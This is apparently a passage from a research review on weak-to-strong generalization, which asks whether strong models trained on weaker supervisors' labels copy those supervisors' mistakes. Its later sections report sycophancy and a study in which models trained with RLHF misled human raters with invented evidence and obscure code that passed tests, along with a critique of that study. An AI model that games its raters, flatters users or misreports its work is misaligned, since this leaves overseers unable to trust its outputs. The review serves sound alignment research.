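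The likely reason is how many mistakes the students saw. The standard teachers had almost memorised the training images. They were only about 61% accurate on new images but got 99.98% of the training images right, so students learning from those same images saw hardly any mistakes. The teachers trained on altered images got about 84% of the training images right, so their students had plenty of mistakes to learn from. Weak-to-strong training is closer to this second case, because the supervisor labels questions it has never seen.

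Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the bias towards errors as a safety concern. Some of this bias may be a ceiling effect, since a competent control already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers, which leaves much more room for agreement to increase on the wrong ones. Even so, the students copied mistakes that the controls did not make.

They also report that the bias towards errors can grow with the student's capacity, which is the opposite of what Burns and colleagues found. The students in the distillation experiments were no larger than their teachers, while those in Burns and colleagues' experiments were larger than their supervisors. The bigger students in the latter experiments also had more pretraining, which may have outweighed any effect of capacity.

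Other work finds that students can inherit a teacher's weaknesses without becoming more accurate. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested students on adversarial images, which were altered to make the teacher misclassify them. These images fooled the students more often than they fooled an independently trained network, even when the students were no more accurate than that network. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brought students' reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this closeness correlated only weakly with performance.

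### Training one model to predict another

A more direct test is to train a language model to predict another model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward* to find out whether models have private knowledge of themselves. They asked questions about how a model would reply to a prompt, such as what the second character of the reply would be, or whether the model would pick the option that brings more wealth. They trained a copy of that model and a different model on the correct answers, then tested both on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training.

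| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama poorly, even though it was the more capable of the two models. Its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples. Before any training, GPT-4o scored 32.6% at predicting itself, which is roughly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer.

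These figures support the second premise, but they come from a task that is harder than predicting a supervisor's label. The predictor has to work out the other model's reply and then a feature of that reply, without writing any steps. Most of the replies were also arbitrary choices, such as the next animal in a list, with no right answer and little in the question to indicate what another model would say. A supervisor's mistake on a science question may be much easier to predict.

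Binder and colleagues found an exception when the task was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, slightly better than the 74.5% Llama scored when predicting itself. Guessing would have scored 50%. Changing an answer under pressure is a broad tendency, which another model can learn from examples.

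*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same thing with smaller models. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each did as well on claims about the other model as on claims about itself.

Whether another model can predict a model's mistake probably depends on what causes it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between public and private information in a model's activations. Public information concerns the question itself, such as its subject, and any model that reads the question can pick it up. Private information concerns the model's own state, such as whether it managed to recall a fact. If a small supervisor fails on nearly every question with a double negative, a student can learn to expect those failures. But if the supervisor fails because it didn't retain an obscure fact from training,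 the question may contain no sign of that.

Asking a strong model to imitate a particular weaker one doesn't seem to be enough to get an accurate imitation. In a one-day project from July 2026, strong models were asked to answer as a named weaker model. Their answers shifted towards a lower level of ability but barely depended on which model was named.

None of these experiments had the same model predict both people and networks. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes come closer. They predicted a question's difficulty for people much better than its difficulty for language models, which is some of the best evidence for a real difference between the two kinds of supervisor. However, human difficulty averages over many people, which removes noise, while the success rate in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* belongs to a single network and keeps all of its quirks. Part of the gap could therefore come from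 comparing a crowd with an individual. This may not matter much for imitation saliency, because a company would probably use a crowd of people where the experiments used one small network.

### Human mistakes in a small model

A small language model is somewhat like a human supervisor because it also learned from human text. In OpenAI's experiments, it learned from the same text as its student. It may say that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, because many people have written that. A large model should find that mistake about as easy to predict as the same mistake from a person. To the extent that a supervisor's mistakes are of this kind, the experiments already include the problem that imitation saliency predicts for the future, and there is less reason to discount the results.

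Other mistakes come from a model's small size. It might lose track of who did what in a long paragraph, or base its answer on a single word in the question. People make such mistakes too, but probably on different questions. Burns and colleagues didn't sort their supervisors' mistakes by origin, so the proportions are unknown. However, error agreement fell as students got larger. If most of the mistakes were human ones, and large models readily copied human mistakes, it should have risen, unless the larger students' better knowledge of the truth outweighed this.

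### Sharing a mistake without simulating it

Large studies of model errors seem at first to contradict the second premise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

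Models can agree even more often on particular questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions from a large benchmark that all 37 models got wrong. On some of them, every model gave the same wrong answer, though the answer key may have been wrong for some of these.

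Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

The measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity by this measure rose with capability.

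Two models can make the same mistake without either one predicting the other. Suppose a small supervisor labels as true the claim that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall, and two large students give the same answer after training on its labels. One student already gave that answer before training. The other used to answer correctly, but switched because it learned that the labels mark popular myths as true. Error agreement counts both students equally, although only the second has learned to simulate its supervisor.

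Comparing a student with its strong ceiling would help show whether it shares its supervisor's mistake out of ignorance or because it is simulating the supervisor. If the student doesn't know the right answer, a copy trained on correct labels for other questions will probably get this one wrong too. If the student is simulating, that copy will probably answer correctly. Simulation therefore reduces PGR, because it lowers the student's accuracy without lowering the ceiling, while shared ignorance lowers both.

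The figures from Kim and colleagues are also weak evidence about simulation because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. A student does the most harm by simulating its supervisor on questions the student could have got right. Kim and colleagues also found that models of similar size make more similar mistakes, so the mistakes of a large student and a small supervisor should be less alike than the averages suggest.

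Shared mistakes can still limit how much a student gains from weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before training, and found that more similar students gained less from the weak labels (a correlation of −0.85). Most of this came from differences in accuracy between the two models, and the correlation was −0.35 after controlling for them. A student with the same gaps in knowledge as its supervisor is less able to correct the supervisor's wrong labels, so it can gain less even if it never learns to simulate the supervisor.

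*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which a student takes on only part of a supervisor's error. In this model, the amount of overlap between several supervisors' errors doesn't determine how accurate the student will be, because the student may filter out the errors they share.

### AI-written text in pretraining data

The second premise may also become less true over time. The models in OpenAI's experiments learned mostly from human-written text. Newer models train on web pages that include much AI-written text, and developers often add more on purpose. A model trained on millions of AI answers may predict such answers almost as well as it predicts human ones.

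Models may be sharing more mistakes because they learn from each other's text. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and developers often use answers written by other models for that training. The study compared only models from different developers, to rule out direct copying within a company, but a company can also train on a rival's outputs. The trend could also have other causes, such as the large amount of human text that models from different companies have in common. Neither this study nor the one by Kim and colleagues isolates the effect of AI-written text.

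However, AI-written text in the training data may make small models' mistakes only slightly easier to predict. Most AI text online probably comes from large chat assistants, and much of it isn't labeled with the model that wrote it. The weak supervisor in an experiment is usually a small model that researchers have just fine-tuned on one task, so its answers have never appeared anywhere. A student trained on a lot of chatbot prose might learn how assistants phrase things and which myths they repeat, but not which science questions this particular supervisor gets wrong. To the extent that AI text does make small models easier to predict, the results of experiments on current models should be discounted less for imitation saliency than OpenAI's 2023 results.

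## What happens when a supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

The third premise of imitation saliency is that a student improves less on a supervisor that is easier to imitate. To test it, researchers have to change how easy the mistakes are to copy while keeping the number of mistakes the same. Otherwise, a student might do worse just because more of its labels were wrong. Burns and colleagues ran three early experiments of this kind with artificial supervisors.

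### Linear probes with predictable and random mistakes

The first experiment used SciQ, a dataset of fairly simple science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family, saved its activations, and trained linear probes on them. Each weak supervisor was a probe that could use only the first few activations, up to some cut-off. It learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000. The student was a probe that could use all the activations, so it could copy any supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations a weight of zero.

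The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the mistakes as well. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the students were trained on a limited number of labels with a mild penalty on large weights.

For comparison, the team took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Students can't predict random flips, and the flips largely cancel out over thousands of examples.

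A third version combined the two. The supervisor used the first 300 activations, and the researchers added varying amounts of random noise to its labels. The students filtered out the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones, so their accuracy was roughly what the supervisor's had been before the noise.

Human labels are probably a similar mixture of careless slips and shared misconceptions. A student that filters out only the slips can be less accurate than its labels. In the earlier example of a labelling pool whose mistakes all fall on a quarter of the questions, a student that learns the majority answer gets that whole quarter wrong, so it scores 75% even though its labels were 80% accurate.

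Probes are a harsh test, because they lack a pretrained language model's bias towards the truth.

### Different mistakes at the same error rate

The second experiment kept the weak model's own labels as a baseline and added five artificial sets with the same error rate. To make each set, Burns and colleagues started from the correct labels and flipped some of them:

- on randomly chosen questions
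- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the strong ceiling was least confident
- on the questions where the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely across the six sets of labels, so label accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from them.

The kind of mistake also affected how training progressed. Students trained on the weak model's labels often generalized well at first, then began to learn its mistakes. Students started copying mistakes much sooner when the mistakes fell on the longest questions. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

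"Wrong on long questions" is a short rule, and a network can easily detect how long a question is. The crossover formula predicts that a student needs few labels to learn a rule like that, which matches the result.

None of these artificial supervisors makes mistakes the way a person does. Burns and colleagues point out that error structures that generalize well, such as random noise, are trivial to find but very unlike the case they care about. The last set may be the closest to human supervision of a superhuman model, since people would get things wrong that the model confidently gets right. But all the mistakes in that set are on the examples where the strong model is most confident, and human mistakes wouldn't fall there so consistently.

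### Writing the label into the question

In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked for the student's opinion. The student only had to repeat the verdict to match its training labels.

| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
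|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With naive fine-tuning, the student gained almost nothing over its supervisor. The confidence loss still produced gains on several tasks, but the average gain was too close to zero, and the spread too wide, to show a reliable benefit.

This is the most direct evidence for the third premise. The added sentence made the supervisor's answer very easy to find, and the student stopped improving on it, even though the sentence didn't remove any of the student's knowledge or make the labels less accurate.

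Putting the label in the prompt is also an extreme case, because the student can repeat a visible answer without predicting anything. A student with a human overseer would have to predict what the person would say, and would sometimes get it wrong. In the crossover formula, putting the label in the prompt brings both the simulator's extra description length and its error rate close to zero. A real human overseer would fall between this case and the original experiments, and these results don't show how quickly PGR drops between the two.

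### Overfitting within one pass through the data

A weak-to-strong student can overfit on its first pass through the data, because what it learns about how its supervisor answers also applies to new questions. Overfitting more usually means that a network has memorized examples it saw many times.

Burns and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass. When the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose early in training and then fell, as it had on the language tasks. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the language tasks.

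On the language tasks, stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest, as a real developer could, gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the true peak. A student that starts copying its supervisor's mistakes looks better when the weak labels are the test, so they can't show when its real accuracy begins to fall. (The gains from ideal stopping may be slightly overstated, since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.)

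Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report significant overfitting in mathematics too. They warn that trying to fix this by removing examples with wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Their method improves both the labels and the questions. Across three families of language models and two mathematics benchmarks, it raised PGR significantly, to as much as 100% for some models.

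General methods for limiting overfitting brought no significant improvement in OpenAI's experiments. Burns and colleagues tried penalizing large weights more heavily, switching off random parts of the network during training, and restricting how much fine-tuning could change each layer. They suggest that such methods could matter more when the student is good at fitting the weak labels, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would work with human supervisors.

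They also added random noise to the weak labels. This made the students worse at simulating their supervisors, especially early in training, but did not improve their final performance. Making imitation harder is therefore not enough to raise PGR, because the student also needs labels clear enough to learn the task from.

### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss changes the target that the student trains towards:

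$$L=\text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

$f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that answer. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It is lowest here when $f(x)$ equals the blended target.

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 70%. If the student's answer is instead rounded to 0 and given a weight $\alpha$ of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so the student becomes slightly more confident that the supervisor is wrong.

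A student trained on its own answers could drift into answering yes to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes, which suits their balanced datasets. They also start $\alpha$ at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have the most influence early on, when the student is still learning what the task is.

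The confidence loss works well if the truth is easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. After a small number of labels, the student answers mostly truthfully, and the loss then protects those answers from later wrong labels. The measurements fit this explanation. The loss reduced agreement between student and supervisor mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor, so it had learned the truth better than the labels it trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training at the ideal point added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under naive fine-tuning.

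The benefit of the confidence loss depends on the size of the models. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. EleutherAI's improvement on most of its datasets could be due to chance, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 in two statistical tests. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings, which show little effect for models of about the sizes EleutherAI used. EleutherAI also tried two variants. One blended in the student's own probabilities without rounding them, and the other trained only on questions where the student was unsure. Neither was convincingly better than plain training.

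### When the most salient answer is the human's

The confidence loss rewards the student for its current answer, however it reached that answer. Once $\alpha$ reaches one half, the supervisor can no longer override the student's answer to any question. If the student's answer rounds to no and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target probability of yes is at most 25%, even when the supervisor is certain that the answer is yes. From then on, the student's answer to a question changes mainly because of what it learns from other questions. For the largest students in OpenAI's experiments, $\alpha$ passed one half about 13% of the way through training, so what the student has learned by then matters a lot.

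The loss helps the student resist wrong labels if the student has learned to tell the truth. But if it has learned to predict a human supervisor, the loss makes it more confident in those predictions. The labels and the student's own answers then contain the same human mistakes, so neither part of the target corrects them.

EleutherAI warns that repeated relabelling may lead a student to whatever is most salient. This applies to the confidence loss too, because it also trains the student on its own answers, although it does so within a single training run and the weak labels still have some influence.

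Methods for getting true answers out of a model without labels have already run into this problem. One of them, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation, on the theory that a model's knowledge should be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement as well as knowledge can. In their experiments, the methods found whichever feature was most prominent. They expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, which is also the difficulty with a human simulator.

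Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. They marked one solution in each pair at random, either by saying in the prompt that a character agreed with it, by adding extra punctuation, or by changing its verb tense. The methods became worse at picking the correct solution as the marker became more salient to the model. In a test on political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the researchers asked in the prompt which were factually correct.

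One method repeatedly fed the model's own labels back to it as examples, much like EleutherAI's relabelling. No method did reliably well. Combining several predictors, or adding some easy questions with correct labels, helped only partly.

The reverse problem occurs when the intended answer isn't salient at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for labels a model finds consistent and easy to predict from one another. The paper reports that this method did no better than guessing when tested on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

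These methods use no labels for the task itself, whereas the confidence loss uses weak labels. Those labels should be enough to rule out verb tense as a guide to the right answer, since verb tense wouldn't match them, but they can't rule out the human's answer, which matches human labels better than the truth does.

Putting the weak label in the prompt made the supervisor's answer about as salient as possible. With the confidence loss, average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The loss did no worse than naive fine-tuning in this test, so it didn't cause the copying, but it no longer offered much protection against it.

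Another proposed remedy carries a similar risk. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where supervisors and training data share a systematic bias. It proposes retraining the student, after the usual weak-to-strong training, on the examples where the student is most confident. This is sensible if the student's most confident answers tend to be correct, but a student that has learned to predict people may be most confident about the mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

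### A guarantee that depends on disagreement

There is a mathematical version of the third premise. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels:

$$\text{err}(\text{student})\le\text{err}(\text{supervisor})-\text{misfit}$$

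Each error is the average squared difference from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student fits the labels more closely, with a misfit of 0.01, the bound rises to 0.09. If the misfit is zero, the student copies the supervisor exactly and has the same error of 0.10.

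The theorem requires three things besides squared error. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The true function must be in that set too. And the student must find the function in the set that best fits the supervisor over all possible questions, not just a sample.

The proof treats every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth, and training picks the point in that region closest to the supervisor. In the triangle formed by the student, the supervisor and the truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving a little towards the truth. By Pythagoras,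 the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

OpenAI's SciQ probes illustrate what happens when the region also contains the supervisor. The closest point to the supervisor is then the supervisor itself, so the student copies it, no matter how well it could have represented the truth. (Those probes used a different loss, so the theorem applies to them only loosely.)

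The condition about convex sets holds if developers freeze the strong model and train only its final linear layer, but generally not if they fine-tune the whole network. In the first case, the guarantee depends on whether a weighted sum of the model's activations can reproduce the supervisor's answers. Lugoloobi and Russell found that a linear probe can predict how hard people find a question. If a probe could also predict people's answers, including the wrong ones, then a student with a human supervisor would have a small misfit and little guaranteed gain.

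Developers can't get around this by making the student disagree more with its supervisor. Only the misfit that remains after the best possible fit counts towards the guarantee, so a student that gives random answers has a large misfit but no guarantee. Charikar and colleagues relax the other conditions, but the guarantee gains extra error terms if the student can only get close to the truth or has a limited number of labels. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In their experiments, the actual gain closely matched the misfit.

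The original theorem covers numerical predictions, while most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions and cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to cross-entropy and a broad family of other losses. For cross-entropy, their guarantee requires penalizing the student when its answers would be surprising given the supervisor's probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning instead penalizes the student when the supervisor's labels are surprising given the student's probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover the way OpenAI and EleutherAI trained their students. To relax the convexity condition, Mulgund and Pabbaraju average the predictions of many linear classifiers, and 100 were enough to get close to the theoretical result in their experiments.

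*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes the assumption that the student can represent the truth, because it doesn't explain why the student usually has to be larger than its supervisor. The paper derives a similar inequality for the average result over possible training runs, with an error term that disappears in an ideal case. In that case, the student's answers equal the average answers of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. This averaging would remove one supervisor's quirks but not a mistake that all the possible supervisors share.

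### Other explanations for the gain

Theorists have proposed several other reasons why students improve on their supervisors, and most of them imply a way to lose the gain.

Copying a supervisor's mistake may force the student to make others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a supervisor that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any review containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can copy this supervisor perfectly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. A linear probe on a pretrained model's representation of the text is more accurate than the supervisor. The probe tends to treat similar reviews alike, and a wrongly labelled review has many similar reviews with correct labels, so copying the mistake would mean getting some of those wrong too.

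This protection depends on which questions the student treats as similar. A model that represents which questions people find confusing might separate those questions from others on the same subject. It could then copy people's mistakes on the confusing questions without getting the others wrong.

**Shared features.** Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, reach a related result by comparing the features that the student and supervisor use. Suppose the task is to identify the make of a car. The supervisor goes by the car's design and the student by its logo. The supervisor's mistakes about design look like random noise to the student, so they average out over enough examples. In a simplified regression model, the share of the supervisor's variance that the student inherits is:

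$$\frac{1}{d_w}\left(d_{s\wedge w}+\frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{s\wedge w})\right)$$

Variance here means error caused by noise in the supervisor's own training data. The supervisor and student use $d_w$ and $d_s$ feature dimensions, $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures their overlap, and $N$ is the number of weak labels. If both use 100 dimensions and there are 10,000 labels, a student with an overlap of 10 inherits about 11% of the variance, while one with an overlap of 90 inherits about 90%. A model that learned its concepts from human writing may overlap heavily with human supervisors. The formula covers only error from noise and does not imply a comparable reduction in a supervisor's systematic mistakes.

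*Accuracy Is Not Value* makes a similar point about choosing supervisors. In its two example cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the first case, the student can't represent most of the supervisors' error, so training filters it out.

**Limited training.** A student may also improve on its supervisor because its training ends before it has copied everything. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one type of simple network, the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to about a hundredth. The length of training affects whether the student gets this improvement, a smaller one or none. *From Linear to Nonlinear*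 (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image network and finds that, with plenty of data, it corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. OpenAI's experiments showed the same pattern.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that limiting data can have the same effect as limiting training time. A student with the same capacity as its supervisor, trained until it fits its labels perfectly, still does better than the supervisor when the number of labels falls within certain ranges. With too few labels it can't learn the task, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise.

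*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes further ways a student can outperform its supervisor in simple models. The student can compensate for a supervisor that had too little regularization (too weak a penalty on complicated solutions), or it can have a penalty that suits the task better. It can also learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and get the hard ones from its own pretraining. This last mechanism is closest to what people hope for from a superhuman model, because the student uses knowledge its supervisor could not have taught it.

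*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) gives a counterexample to a strong version of the third premise. In its mathematical model, the student can represent the supervisor perfectly, and the supervisor's labels are barely better than random guesses. With enough of these labels, the student still becomes accurate. So a student that can imitate its supervisor won't necessarily do so. For human overseers, the premise has to be about how readily the student learns to imitate them from their labels. A student that could predict people perfectly might still give true answers if training stopped early enough.

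## Whether training on human judgments teaches models human mistakes

A model that can predict people's answers may never use that ability when it answers questions. To show that a model is giving human answers instead of better ones, researchers have to rule out the possibility that it doesn't have better ones to give. They can compare the model with a copy trained on correct answers, ask the question under other conditions, or look for the right answer in the model's activations. Several of the best-known studies of human error in language models include no such check.

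The origin of a mistake also matters, because a model can learn a false belief from its pretraining text before it is trained on any human labels. The worry about human supervision is that people's labels will teach the model such mistakes or keep it from dropping them.

### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief. The best model in the original study, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, even though larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form.

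Larger models are better at predicting text, including text that repeats popular errors. It is less clear whether those models had also learned the right answers. GPT-3's score changed with the prompt, which suggests that it sometimes had, but the benchmark doesn't test this for each question. The failure rate is also a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team tried many of the questions on GPT-3 while writing them and dropped most of the ones it consistently answered correctly.

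OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with human feedback, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as the original GPT-3, which had no training on human judgments. On these questions, training on human judgments removed more mistakes than it added, presumably because the labellers knew the myths were false or could look them up. We can't infer from this result how such training affects answers about myths the labellers themselves believe.

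TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been online for years, so newer models have probably trained on them. Turner and Kurzeja also showed in 2025 that a test-taker could score nearly 80% on a multiple-choice version by following a few simple rules, without reading the questions.

A 2023 experiment distinguished more clearly between what a model does not know and what it knows but does not use. Researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA to pick the better of two responses to everyday instructions, using correct labels, and then tested it on other kinds of material. To estimate what the model was capable of, they also fine-tuned copies on the test material. On unfamiliar subjects, languages and levels of difficulty, the model correctly judged about 85% of the examples it was capable of judging. On sets built to catch particular failures, including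 TruthfulQA and tests of human-like biases, that share was 53%, about the same as guessing. The model tended to favour responses that resembled internet text.

A model trained only on correct labels can therefore still favour a myth over a fact on questions unlike its training examples, even if it is able to learn the difference. Some of the gap between the model and a copy fine-tuned on the test material could be due to missing knowledge, since fine-tuning may teach the copy facts the original hadn't learned.

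### Agreement with the user

Human ratings are less reliable when the user has stated an opinion. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes research in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and models trained on such preferences sometimes agreed with the user even when this made their answers less accurate. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that its answers were unreliable.

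Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings has this effect. They count only agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys, which leaves out mistakes a model would make without any cue. In an idealized version of RLHF, training reweights the base model's responses according to their reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

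Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward learned from ratings, and $\beta$ how hard training pushes for reward. If the base model agrees with the false belief with probability $p$, training changes that probability by:

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

The two $m$ terms are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses that agree with the user and over responses that correct the user, and $Z$ is its average over all responses.

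Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time, and the reward for agreeing is one point higher than the reward for correcting. Agreement rises to 54% with $\beta=1$ and to 76% with $\beta=2$. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises agreement to about 3% and 7%. A model that puts high probability on the truth whatever the user believes has little agreement to amplify, much as a weak-to-strong student that puts high probability on the right answer can avoid copying a wrong label. In the experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration tested.

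Some studies of sycophancy also show that the models had the right answer. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues had models answer questions and then objected to the answers. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and from wrong to right in about 44%. Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write messages recommending one medicine over another, although both were the same drug. The models could match the two names, but *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that they complied with illogical requests like these up to 100% of the time.

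Other measurements are harder to interpret. Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave models subtly false theorems to prove, and GPT-5 treated them as true 29% of the time. It may have deferred to the user or failed to notice that the theorems were false.

Sycophancy is relevant to human supervision because it shows models learning a systematic weakness of their raters from the ratings, although it isn't human simulation.

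### Answers that win approval

In RLHF, developers deliberately train a reward model to simulate human supervisors' judgments. The chatbot itself doesn't have to predict those judgments. Training reinforces whatever answers the reward model scores highly, which may include persuasive wrong ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real raters. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. The raters also became worse at judging it:

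| Task | Source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model of how people judge such arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories | Model of general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models supported wrong answers about the stories with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

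The study doesn't show whether the models knew their answers were wrong. A probe that can detect planted faults in another model's code did little better than guessing here. The probe may have missed the models' knowledge, or there may have been none to find.

Ignorance looks like the better explanation for the story questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually couldn't have found the answer. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they couldn't penalize invented evidence.

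Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three setups with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy was lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also seems to depend on the older model. They didn't repeat the part with human raters. The original team replied that cutting long inputs is common, and that withholding the story from the reward model mimics people who are too rushed to read it.

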